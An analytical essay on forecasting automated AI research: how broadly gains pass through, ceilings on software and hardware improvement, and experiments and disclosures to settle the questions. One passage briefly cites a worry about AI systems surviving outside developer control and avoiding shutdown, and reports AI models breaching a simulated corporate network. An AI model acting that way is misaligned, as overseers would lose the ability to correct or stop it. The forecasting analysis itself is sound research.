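Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which is the statistical argument for broad gains. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that a single factor explains 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) puts the share at 79 per cent for recent leading models, though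 its structural and predictive tests give conflicting results for benchmarks of economically useful work.

A correlation does not measure pass-through, even when it is as high as these. Suppose a company releases five models, each 10 points better than the last at code and 1 point better at law. The correlation between the two scores is 1, even though law gains only a tenth as much as code. High correlations rule out the possibility that models improve only at code, but they are compatible with almost any pass-through above zero.

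Past correlations may also arise because newer models usually have more compute and more data of every kind, which raises all their scores at once. An automated research loop that improves only software, and mostly for tasks with a clear score, could break this pattern. The choice of benchmarks also matters, because most have answers that are easy to mark. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats the strong common factor partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

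Some pairs of benchmarks appear barely related. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one factor explains 90 per cent of the variation across five benchmarks, yet the correlation between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge, is only 0.04. That correlation may be based on as few as five models, so it is a reason to collect more data but weak evidence that the two tests are unrelated.

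### What one index can hide

The Epoch Capabilities Index describes each model with a single number. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, chose this assumption for its simplicity and acknowledge that real abilities don't reduce to one number. It works fairly well, and its errors show how models' strengths differ. Claude models score higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images as well as text. Google's Gemini models score higher than predicted on GeoBench.

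Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds the same pattern in benchmark scores, where it appears as a second dimension that is much smaller than the first and only borderline significant. Models that score high on it are good at acting as agents but weak at vision and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) adds that the gap in mathematics may be closing, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are within one point of their general scores. That could be a spillover from better research, or Anthropic could have trained harder on mathematics. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing what went into the training.

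An index can hide much larger gaps than these. An index that averages ten benchmarks could include eight that test code and mathematics and rise by 10 points a year, and two that test messier work and rise by 1. The index would rise by 8.2 points a year, the same as if all ten benchmarks had risen by 8.2.

Separate indices solve this problem, but equal gains in score can still differ in importance. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the relation between a score and what people care about can take almost any shape. An autopilot that is right 99 per cent of the time is useless, because its value depends on the last fraction of a per cent. For scientific breakthroughs, a success rate of 1 per cent could change the world. A 5-point gain therefore means different things in different fields and at different points on the same scale. Measuring ability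 in human working time or comparing each ability with its own past reduces the problem but does not remove it.

Using one pass-through for all work would be misleading. A forecaster could start with 0.5 to 1 for work that a program can check and 0.05 to 0.5 for the rest. These ranges are guesses, wide enough to include both Reed's view and a moderate version of the opposing one. A single careful run of the test would be a better basis for a forecast than either range.

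### Economic breadth and breadth of risk

Someone who forecasts wages needs a different summary of the same results than someone who forecasts catastrophes. According to Cotra, for AI to replace every job, a condition has to hold in all fields, including the most cautious and heavily regulated ones, while for AI to cause a disaster, a condition has to hold in only one.

Economic breadth is the average pass-through across abilities, with each ability weighted by how much people would pay for it. If pass-through is 0.7 for software and 0.1 for everything else, and software accounts for 5 per cent of the value of all work, the average is 0.13. If automated research then makes AI a hundred times better at research, its ability in software rises about 25-fold and its ability in everything else about 1.6-fold.

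The economic data are mixed. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in 2026. Part of that acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Anthropic has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so total growth speeds up even if neither company's does. Rising revenue could also come largely from one field, such as software. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

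Adoption depends on the consequences of errors, which Narayanan stresses, as well as on ability. AI research assistants are more useful than shopping agents partly because a flawed report wastes some time, while a wrong purchase wastes money. The risk of errors slows legitimate uses more than harmful ones. A company can't let an agent make a serious mistake once in every hundred transactions, but a criminal can often try again after 99 failed attacks.

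A list of dangerous abilities, each with its own pass-through and threshold, therefore records breadth of risk better than an economic average, which would give almost no weight to the ability to break into company networks. Cybersecurity comes first on that list because it depends on code and a program can often check whether an attack worked. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models could break into its hardest simulated company network without human help.

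Narayanan replies that defenders can automate too, so the outcome depends on the balance between attack and defence. Figures collected by METR give him some support so far. In the first half of 2026, the number of newly disclosed vulnerabilities rose by 45 per cent on the previous six months, but the number that attackers are known to have exploited rose by only 10 per cent. Exploitation can come months or years after disclosure, so the gap may still close.

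Other dangers depend on skills that are harder to check. Cotra worries about AI systems that can earn money, survive outside their developer's control and avoid being shut down. Persuading people and running an organisation are hard to score, so if Reed is right, these abilities will develop more slowly than hacking. A forecaster who expects narrow gains should then lower the estimate for these risks and leave the estimate for cyberattacks unchanged.

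## How to estimate where the gains stop

How much any useful or dangerous ability improves also depends on how far research can go before it runs out of improvements. Two forecasters can agree about software and still estimate ceilings that differ by a factor of a million, because one assumes AI can design better chips and the other holds the chips fixed. A forecaster therefore has to state what is improving, from what starting point, and which inputs stay the same.

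### A ceiling on what?

Better algorithms can cut the compute needed for a given ability or raise the ability that a given amount of compute allows. Cuts in compute have an obvious limit, since no program running on a pocket calculator will ever match a top human expert. Davidson and Houlden estimate the limit on how far ability can rise with compute held fixed. Most measurements of past progress are of cuts in compute, such as the fall in compute needed to match GPT-2, so they are a poor guide to how much further ability can rise at fixed compute.

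Whether there is a ceiling can depend on the choice of measure. If an AI system's success rate on some kind of task rises from 99 to 99.9 to 99.99 per cent, the average number of tasks between failures rises from 100 to 1,000 to 10,000. The success rate is close to its maximum, but the number of tasks between failures can keep growing without limit. Ord gives an example of this kind and notes that METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the second measure. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in METR's tests, but it might still be bad at learning on the job or at thinking of anything new.

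Most estimates of the ceiling use algorithmic efficiency instead. But as Cunningham and colleagues point out, efficiency could keep rising, or even rise faster, after models reach a hard limit on ability.

### Ord's six limits

Ord lists six limits that could stop the process. Roughly in the order that a self-improving system might meet them, they are:

1. The starting system. It may have weaknesses that its successors never overcome, or each new system may be so much larger and more complicated that further improvement becomes too hard.
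2. Training data. Some fields depend on knowledge that people can't put into words or that makes sense only in its context, and the loop may have no way to collect it.
3. Algorithms. Even the best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than some other design running on the same compute.
4. Hardware. Even the best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
5. Resources. The solar system has one star out of about 200 billion in the galaxy, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
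6. Intelligence itself. A perfect reasoner would still have to do experiments, could still lose an unbalanced game, and could not predict every chaotic system.

The ceiling is the lowest limit that the loop can't get past. Some limits may move, because AI researchers could invent a successor to neural networks or find new sources of data. Cunningham and colleagues think that better filtering of web text was probably a one-time gain, but that laboratories may be able to keep producing practice tasks for post-training, with AI helping to design them. Intelligence explosions that start from different systems could also end at different levels.

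### The distance to the limits of software

Davidson and Houlden use human learning as a halfway mark. They start from an estimate that a person's brain performs about 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning, and they assume that training the first AI able to do all AI research takes 10^28 operations. Such an AI would learn 10,000 times less efficiently than a person, a gap of four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Because both figures are uncertain, Davidson and Houlden allow for a gap of two to six orders of magnitude.

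People are not the best possible learners either. Davidson and Houlden list seven ways in which software could beat the brain and guess how much each is worth:

| Possible advantage over human learning | Guessed gain |
|---|---|
| Much more training data for the size of the system | 10–100,000× |
| A larger share of the data relevant to the job | 3–10× |
| Better explanations and examples | 3–300× |
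| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100× |
| Combining what makes the most able people able | 3–10× |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3–30× |
| Direct communication between copies | 3–10× |

The largest guess comes from the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. The brain has roughly 10^14 connections, but a person who takes in one piece of data a second for 30 years sees only about 10^9 pieces. By the Chinchilla rule, that is far too little data for a model of the brain's size. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the rule might not apply to brains, but if it does, a smaller model trained on more data could do as well with about 30,000 times less compute.

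Multiplying the seven low guesses gives about 7,000, or roughly 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high guesses gives about 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was extremely high and suspected they had counted some gains twice, so they cut the high estimate to 10. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives their final range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this range equals 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace, from software alone.

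Even the low end would be a very large change. Davidson and Houlden cite Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a millionfold gain might give a company 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and considerably more capable.

The range also depends on when the count begins. Davidson and Houlden add three orders of magnitude if it starts when AI is only beginning to help, instead of when AI can replace every human researcher.

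### Is the range too narrow?

Readers objected that the estimate's range is much too narrow for the evidence behind it. For example, Davidson and Houlden guess that a fundamentally better learning algorithm would bring a 3- to 30-fold gain, but known physics does not rule out a gain of 300-fold or 3 million-fold. Davidson replied that he had asked people with relevant expertise to guess the size of each gain. He accepted that the true uncertainty is far wider than the range suggests, and that this part of the estimate is especially poorly grounded.

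The cut from fourteen to ten is also open to question. Davidson and Houlden note that software has no record of gains this large, since the best-documented case is a hundredfold improvement over three years in the cost of matching GPT-2. But that case measures savings at a fixed level of ability, where there is probably less room to improve. Other technologies have improved by comparable amounts. The cost of a transistor, for example, fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Taking the midpoint of each of the seven guesses on a logarithmic scale gives about nine orders of magnitude beyond human learning, near the top of Davidson and Houlden's final range.

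There is as much reason to extend the range downwards, because the low end assumes that all seven advantages are real and that AI researchers can find them without any new chips. Davidson and Houlden mention two sceptics, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that a burst of software progress would last for more than one order of magnitude. A range of 1 to 20 orders of magnitude would include the sceptics' view and the uncut high guesses. That is almost too wide to be useful, but nothing published so far justifies a much narrower range.

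A very rough estimate of the ceiling is enough for forecasting the first few years' worth of progress, but the ceiling is one of the main inputs to forecasts of the most extreme outcomes. In Davidson and Houlden's simulations, the software loop fits at least three years of AI progress into one year 57 per cent of the time, and at least ten years 18 per cent of the time. When Davidson raised the ceiling by six orders of magnitude, the chance of the three-year result hardly changed, while the chance of the ten-year result rose by about ten percentage points.

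### When chips and factories improve too

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also covers the room for improvement in hardware. It puts the limit for software at about 12 orders of magnitude, close to the middle of Davidson and Houlden's range. It then considers AI that designs better chips, followed by AI and robots that build more of them.

| What AI improves | Extra room | Total | Main delay |
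|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 10^12 | 10^12 | Months to train a new model |
| Chip designs | 10^6 | 10^18 | Many months to adapt factories and make new chips |
| Number of chips, using energy on Earth | 10^5 | 10^23 | Years to build factories |
| Number of chips, using all the sun's energy | 10^9 | 10^32 | |

The estimate of six orders of magnitude for chip designs comes from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy physically needed to erase one bit of information. Today's kind of chip could achieve only about two of the six orders. The other four would need new technology, and reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might allow gains beyond six.

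These hardware limits are based on physics, so they are firmer than the guesses about learning. Most of the uncertainty in the totals therefore comes from software, which the laws of physics do little to constrain.

The table also shows why a plateau on fixed chips may be temporary. In one scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, software improves very quickly by about three orders of magnitude and then slows down. Later, better chips and more factories start another, slower rise. Someone who had estimated only the software ceiling would have predicted the first plateau but missed the growth over the following decade.

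### A cost that AI cannot cut

All these estimates assume that every part of the system can keep improving. A loop can stop much earlier if AI improves most parts and leaves one untouched.

Suppose that training a model costs 100 units of compute, and that AI can reduce 90 of them but not the other 10. If AI makes the first part k times as efficient, the total cost becomes 10 + 90/k. However large k gets, the cost never falls below 10, so the total gain can't exceed tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues write the same relationship as

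1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A is overall efficiency, A₁ is the efficiency of the part that AI can't improve, and A₂ is the efficiency of the part that it can. (The arithmetic is the same as in Tadepalli's example of research in which people must still do a tenth of the work. But his example limits how fast research goes, and this one limits how far it gets.)

Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. For example, the first tenfold improvement in AI's ability at its part of the problem might take a year, the second six months and the third three months.

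| Improvement in AI's part | Time for the latest step | Total gain so far | Overall pace during the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 12 months | 5.3-fold | 5.3-fold a year |
| 100-fold | 6 months | 9.2-fold | 3.0-fold a year |
| 1,000-fold | 3 months | 9.9-fold | 1.4-fold a year |

The part of the work that AI can improve keeps getting faster, but overall progress slows almost to nothing because that part soon makes up very little of the total cost. A laboratory that reported only its progress on that part would seem to be in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

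Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results take few resources to check, such as making finished models run faster, and least with work whose results take many, such as designing a new kind of network. Gains from the first kind of work are therefore likely to run out first. The tenfold limit holds only until AI can improve the remaining part, at which point a new spurt may begin.

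### Algorithms that need more compute

Gains can also stall because the best algorithms need more compute than the laboratory has. The usual assumption is that a model's ability, C, equals A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here min(A, T) means the smaller of A and T. While A is smaller than T, the formula is A × T, and doubling A doubles ability. Once A is larger than T, the formula becomes T × T, so ability stays at T² however efficient the algorithms become.

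For example, let T be 100 and A be 20, in arbitrary units. Ability is 20 × 100 = 2,000. Better algorithms can raise A to 100, which brings ability to 10,000, a fivefold gain. In general, the gain still available at fixed compute is T ÷ A. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing. If the company then doubles its compute to 200, ability rises to 200 × 200 = 40,000. Ability quadruples because the company can use more of what its researchers had already discovered.

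This also produces a spurt, but one that ends abruptly. If algorithmic efficiency normally triples each year, the fivefold gain takes about 18 months. With a fourfold speed-up, it takes between four and five months. In this formula, progress runs at full speed until it reaches the limit, whereas a requirement that AI can't reduce slows progress gradually and so gives some warning.

The formula exaggerates a real pattern, since Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest past gains depended on large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues' other reading of that evidence is that laboratories found such algorithms because growing compute gave them a reason to look. They could not test methods that would pay off only with compute they would never have. If this reading is right, the limit would be less strict. With a permanently fixed stock of chips, AI researchers might turn to methods that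 get more out of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. This shift, which economists call directed technical change, would allow rapid self-improvement to continue.

The NanoGPT speedrun gives the second reading some support, because its contributors have made training more than twenty times faster without using more chips. They borrowed many of the early methods, perhaps from work on larger models, so the contest doesn't show how far a laboratory cut off from outside research could get. But it suggests that the strict formula is too pessimistic about progress with a small, fixed amount of compute.

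### An exact limit for one component

Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The theoretical limit for this one operation is known exactly, because a November 2026 proof showed that the exponent is 9/4.

The schoolbook method multiplies two n-by-n matrices with about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen reduced this to about n^2.81, and by 2024 the exponent was down to about 2.371. It cannot go below 2, because the answer has n² entries, and Alman and Li (2026) note that researchers often conjectured that 2 was the true value. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains the method that reaches 9/4, or 2.25.

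Maier sets out the proof that the exponent can't go below 9/4, because any method needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions aren't counted. The proof assumes that some algorithm does better and shows that using it repeatedly would shrink certain networks below their proven minimum size. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports an independent rebuild of the Lean version, which passed two separate proof checkers.

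Limits on faster matrix multiplication may appear to put a tight ceiling on AI. For matrices with 10,000 rows, lowering the exponent from 2.371 to 2.25 reduces the number of operations only about threefold, ignoring constant factors. If matrix multiplication made up 90 per cent of the computation used in training and came to need a third as much, total computation would fall from 100 units to 40, a 2.5-fold reduction.

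The proof doesn't limit AI progress in this way. The exponent concerns very large matrices, and it leaves out constant factors and the time a chip spends moving numbers, which matter a great deal in practice. Maier expects no change to practical computing. The theorem also concerns exact products of arbitrary matrices, whereas a neural network can often work with approximate answers or with matrices that are mostly zeros.

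Most importantly, the theorem limits how efficient one operation can be, not how many operations a model needs to learn something. Chinchilla's better balance between model size and training text saved compute without making any multiplication more efficient. Similarly, a "mixture of experts" skips most of a network's multiplications for each token.

The history of the exponent also shows that trends can be a poor guide to ceilings. After the long standstill, a forecaster might reasonably have concluded that the limit was close to 2.37, while one who trusted the common conjecture would have said 2. The first estimate would have been too high and the second too low. Maier also describes an earlier result that one particular kind of argument could not get below 9/4. Like Ord's limit on neural networks, this was a limit on a method. It remained open whether another method could do better until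 the November proof ruled that out.

### Signs that a ceiling is near

The most obvious sign of an approaching ceiling is that progress slows while research effort stays the same. In Davidson and Houlden's model, the return to research falls steadily, so the slowdown starts long before the ceiling. On other curves, such as the logistic curve Ord uses, it comes very late. The logistic curve is S-shaped, and its growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling has been reached. Suppose that ability starts by growing tenfold a year. At 1 per cent of the ceiling, growth is only 1 per cent slower than at the start. A year later, ability is at about 10 per cent of the ceiling and growth is 10 per cent slower, a change far too small to detect with today's measures. After one more year, ability is at 50 per cent and growth has halved. If AI research ran ten times as fast, those two years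 would take about ten weeks.

Progress can also slow for reasons unrelated to the ceiling on software. A company might have moved chips from running experiments to serving customers, or AI might have used up the improvements available in one component. Before lowering an estimate of the ceiling, a forecaster should check whether experiment compute has changed and whether progress has slowed in every part of the system or only in some.

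Progress can continue after acceleration ends, which makes it easy to place the ceiling too early. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, the fast exponential growth that Ord expects could last for many orders of magnitude before the plateau. If generations have stopped getting shorter but each one still brings the usual gain, the ceiling is probably not close.

Sometimes AI agents stop finding improvements however much a laboratory spends on them, as in METR's NanoGPT test. Cunningham and colleagues link this to an "apple-picking" model of research, in which agents quickly find the easy improvements and then almost none. But stronger researchers may still find improvements that these agents can't. A better test is to give the problem to stronger models and human experts, and to suspect a ceiling only if they get stuck at the same point.

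Evidence of a ceiling is more reliable when engineers can calculate a component's limit and the component is already close to it, as with a program that uses 95 per cent of a chip's capacity. This evidence applies only to that component, though, and researchers may still find a design that doesn't need the program at all.

Finally, an unusually large jump in performance when new chips arrive suggests that a lack of compute had been limiting the gains from better algorithms. The jump alone is weak evidence, because companies often add data and staff at the same time. A laboratory could test this directly by training models of several sizes with its old and new methods. If the newest methods help only in the largest runs, gains on the existing chips are probably close to running out. If they help equally at every size, a lack of compute is unlikely to be what stops the loop next.

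## How to check whether the three estimates are independent

Estimates of speed, generality and the ceiling can depend on each other even when they are made separately. The variables themselves may be linked. Even if they aren't, the available data may not let a forecaster tell their effects apart, just as someone who sees only that a car is slowing down can't tell whether the road is ending or getting steeper.

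In the models, the three variables can mostly vary separately. Ord's theorem puts speed and the ceiling in different conditions, and Cunningham and colleagues' condition for acceleration leaves out broad capability. In practice, one cause often affects several of them. A method that let models learn from far fewer examples would probably raise all three. Early help from AI could move them in opposite directions. Davidson and Houlden note that if full automation would make software progress 30 times as fast, weaker systems may already have made it 10 times as fast and used up the easy improvements. A large early speed-up would then leave a lower return to research and less room below the ceiling.

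### Speed and the ceiling

Progress slows as ideas get harder to find and as software nears a ceiling. Suppose two laboratories have fixed stocks of chips, and the first doubling of software takes two months at each. For both, the effect of extra labour is set to Davidson and Houlden's central value (p = 0.3). Laboratory A has a return to research of 0.75 and no ceiling. Laboratory B's return starts at 0.9 and follows the rule in Davidson and Houlden's model, falling to zero once software has improved a thousandfold.

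| Doubling | Laboratory A (no ceiling) | Laboratory B (thousandfold ceiling) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.0 months | 2.0 months |
| 3rd | 2.3 months | 2.1 months |
| 5th | 2.6 months | 2.6 months |
| 8th | 3.2 months | 5.9 months |
| 10th | 3.7 months | 27 months |

The first five doublings take each laboratory about 11 months, and the time for each doubling differs between the two by at most 7 per cent. The next five take laboratory A 16 months and laboratory B 50 months.

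The early data do contain a clue, because each doubling at A takes 7 per cent longer than the last, while at B the increase grows from 2 per cent for the second doubling to 13 per cent for the fifth. But a forecaster would need measurements accurate to a few per cent to see this difference, and reasonable methods of measuring Anthropic's acceleration gave values from 1.1 to 2.9.

An estimate of one variable can also depend on an assumption about another. Davidson and Houlden first put the return to research at 1.7, then lower it because software will have used up some of its room for improvement by 2030. They assume a ceiling ten orders of magnitude away, so the return falls by 0.17 with each order of progress, and three orders bring it down to about 1.2. With a ceiling six orders away, the low end of their range, the same adjustment would give 0.85, and progress would slow from the start.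 With a ceiling sixteen orders away, it would give about 1.4. So a forecaster who uses their method and changes the ceiling has to change the return as well.

Speed can have its own limit, which is easy to mistake for the ceiling. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers makes software progress only about 30 times as fast, because they run short of compute for experiments. The example assumes that ρ (rho), a measure of how well thinking can replace experiments, is −0.2. Speed has a limit only when ρ is below zero. A forecaster might see the speed-up level off and conclude that software is nearly perfect, when it could still improve by many orders of magnitude.

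### Speed and generality

Most measures of speed come from tasks with checkable answers. Suppose such tasks make up nine-tenths of an index, all abilities used to improve at the same rate, and the index is now rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Every ability may be improving 1.9 times as fast, or the abilities tested by checkable tasks may be improving twice as fast and the rest at the same rate as before.

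A company can also raise such an index by buying more practice tasks, even if its research is no faster. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that current tests of AI research ability mostly cover software engineering, whereas real research has vaguer goals, takes longer and requires coordination between projects.

Generality may also affect speed directly. Toner and colleagues describe AI research as a ladder that runs from engineering through experiments and new ideas to strategy and leadership. Work on the upper rungs is hard to score automatically. If gains don't carry over to messy work in general, they may not carry over to these parts of research either, which would leave people as a bottleneck. A forecaster who expects low generality for this reason should also expect less compounding. Toner and colleagues warn that evidence from the top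 of the ladder may appear only shortly before full automation, so they suggest measuring how long AI takes to climb from each rung to the next.

### Generality and the ceiling

Suppose AI systems level off at 92 per cent on a test of medical diagnosis. The test may have too few hard questions to measure further progress, research gains may have stopped carrying over to medicine, or the self-improvement loop may have stopped producing gains at all.

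To find out which explanation is right, a forecaster can start by giving the models harder cases. If newer models still do better on these, the old test was saturated. If they don't, the forecaster can then check whether algorithmic efficiency and AI research ability are still rising. If they are, pass-through to medicine has probably fallen. If they have levelled off too, on tests that still have room for higher scores, a ceiling becomes more likely.

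The opposite mistake is to treat unlimited growth on a narrow measure as evidence of a high ceiling. Ord borrows from physics the distinction between real infinities and those that come only from the choice of coordinates. The first mathematical description of a black hole contained an infinity at its edge, and physicists took decades to establish that it was of the second kind. Likewise, an infinite average time between failures means only that an AI system has become perfectly reliable at one kind of task.

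### Linear on one scale, exponential on another

Ord uses chess to show how much the choice of scale matters. The Elo ratings of chess programs have risen roughly in a straight line, so researchers sometimes call their progress linear. The same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a given opponent, because Elo is a logarithmic scale on which 400 points correspond to a tenfold change in those odds. A program that gains 50 points a year improves its odds by about a third each year.

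Progress can speed up on one scale while slowing down on another. In one of Ord's examples, ability after t years is t^10. It is 1 after one year, 1,024 after two, about 59,000 after three and just over a million after four. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, these values are 0, 3.0, 4.8 and 6.0, so each year adds less than the one before.

Forecasters should therefore choose a scale before they look for an acceleration, and preferably check the result on another scale. The choice of scale also affects estimates of pass-through. If a forecaster measures research ability in effective compute and legal ability as a percentage of correct answers, the legal score has to flatten as it approaches 100%. Pass-through will then seem to fall even if each new model helps lawyers as much as the last one did.

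Some conclusions don't depend on the scale. If two measures always grow without limit together, either both reach infinity by a given date or neither does. But whether growth is faster than exponential can still depend on the scale, and that question matters more for real systems.

### Why local data can't settle the long run

Ord also warns that returns measured over a limited range neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on the whole path. For example, one loop might improve at a rate proportional to A^1.1, where A is ability, and another at a rate proportional to A × ln A. When A is 1,000, one per cent more ability raises the rate of improvement by 1.10 per cent in the power-law loop and by 1.14 per cent in the logarithmic one. The logarithmic loop looks more explosive at that point, but only the power-law loop reaches infinity at a definite date. The logarithmic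 loop grows faster than any exponential but always stays finite. The difference shows up only at much higher levels of ability, as the logarithmic loop's 1.14 per cent falls towards 1 per cent.

Rising growth rates don't settle the matter either. Ord imagines a measure of intelligence that grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. If the rate kept rising by ten points a month, the measure would be about 310 times its starting level after a year, but it would never become infinite.

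Local measurements are still useful. Ord counts an elasticity above 1 as evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as evidence against. He would also look at how the elasticity is changing and how far the generation time can shrink. His warning matters most for the ceiling and the most extreme forecasts, and less for next year's pace. A loop also doesn't need to explode to be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

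### Why new data may not end the disagreement

A main finding of the workshop that Toner and colleagues described in January 2026 is that new data may not resolve experts' disagreements. Most participants with strong views expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that levels off much earlier.

People who expect fast progress and people who expect slow progress could each explain away evidence against their view. When models struggle with a mouse and keyboard, the slow-progress group sees a sign of limited general intelligence, while the fast-progress group blames software tools that someone will soon improve. When AI automates more research tasks, the fast-progress group thinks this will help automate the rest, while the slow-progress group replies that those tasks were unusually easy to specify and check. If nobody has yet run into a bottleneck, it may not exist,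 or it may not have begun to matter.

Reactions to the doubled pace at Anthropic fit this description. Cotra treats the doubling as a stage in a process that will compound by default, while others attribute much of it to new training methods or extra experiment compute. METR's researchers say the evidence for each possible bottleneck is not overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

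It would help if both groups wrote down what they expect before the data arrive. Toner and colleagues describe four patterns that could serve as a starting point:

- In an explosion, AI takes over more and more of the research, progress gets faster, and bottlenecks soon give way.
- In a fizzle, AI also takes over more and more of the research, but each improvement is too small to sustain the next, and abilities level off early.
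- Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about systems with several bottlenecks, some tasks stay out of AI's reach and hold back the overall pace.
- In an expanding pie, progress may be very fast, but people keep finding new kinds of necessary work that AI can't yet do.

A regularly updated list of the tasks people still do at a laboratory would help distinguish the last two. Under Amdahl's law, the same tasks stay on the list, whereas in an expanding pie, new tasks keep replacing old ones. An explosion and a fizzle would both empty the list, so telling them apart also requires measuring the pace of progress.

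### Experiments that would separate the variables

Most of the evidence comes from observing companies whose staff, compute and methods all change at once. Whitfill and Wu used such data and got results ranging from no serious compute bottleneck to an almost absolute one. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that experiments are now the best way to get better evidence.

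Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute. Because this would be expensive, they suggest using AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

The size of the change matters a lot. The next table uses two formulas for research output that weight labour and compute equally. In one, ρ is zero and speed has no limit. In the other, ρ is −0.2 and output can rise at most 32-fold, about the limit in the earlier example.

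| Research labour, with compute fixed | Output if ρ is 0 | Output if ρ is −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 1.41× | 1.40× |
| 10 times | 3.2× | 2.8× |
| 100 times | 10× | 6.0× |
| 1,000 times | 32× | 10× |
| Unlimited | No limit | 32× |

A trial that doubled labour would produce a difference of about 1 per cent, which is too small to detect reliably in real research. A hundredfold increase would produce a clear difference, but only AI labour could make it affordable. Hundreds of agents also duplicate each other's work, which the table ignores. The experimenters would therefore have to vary the number of agents and the compute separately, to avoid mistaking the effects of poor coordination for those of a chip shortage.

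Cunningham and colleagues also want a randomised trial to measure how much researchers' productivity rises when they use a more capable model. They consider this effect the hardest part of the loop to estimate. A company could run the trial by giving some researchers its newest model while others kept the previous one.

They also ask for measurements of algorithmic efficiency at several scales, which would show how far the historical rate of progress applies to a self-improvement loop running on a fixed set of chips.

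For generality, Toner and colleagues suggest tracking whether AI systems need less data to learn new tasks as research becomes more automated. They would also measure how much training in simulation helps with real work, and whether automated data collection succeeds. They want better tests of how systems handle messy tasks and learn new skills while working. Whoever builds these tests should not share the tasks with the AI laboratories.

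### What companies could disclose

Outsiders can't run most of these experiments, so they depend on what companies publish. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, including trials that compare people, AI systems and mixed teams on the same research tasks, how a company divides its compute between activities, and compute's share of research spending. Governments could collect the sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry.

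Cunningham and colleagues ask for the split of spending between staff, data, experiments and AI researchers, and for the training compute of models released since 2024. Ord suggests requiring laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

Companies already publish some of this. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have reported how productive their contributors are. OpenAI has also reported how quickly it runs experiments and how often agents succeed or need human help on tasks of different lengths. Neither company has said what level of these metrics would trigger limits.

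Toner and colleagues warn that strict disclosure laws could backfire, because companies that now share some information with governments informally might instead let their lawyers decide what to release.

### Combining the three estimates

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50 per cent chance to each of three outcomes: automation at least triples the pace of AI progress, software on existing chips can improve at least a millionfold, and at least half the gain carries over to work that is hard to check. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent.

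Now suppose the three outcomes share causes. The forecaster still gives high speed a 50 per cent chance, but would give a high ceiling 70 per cent if speed were high, and broad gains 80 per cent if both were high. The chance of all three is then 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 28 per cent, more than twice what it would be if they were independent.

The forecaster also has to lower some other chances to keep each outcome at 50 per cent overall. The chance of a high ceiling must fall to 30 per cent if speed is low, and the chance of broad gains must average about 34 per cent across all the cases in which speed or the ceiling is low. Someone who raises the first two chances to 70 and 80 per cent without lowering the others has become more confident in large gains generally, as well as in the link between the outcomes.

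Dependence can also lower the joint probability. If rapid early progress uses up the available improvements, the later chances might fall to 30 and 40 per cent, making the chance of all three 6 per cent. When each of the three has a 50 per cent chance on its own, the joint probability can be anywhere from zero to 50 per cent.

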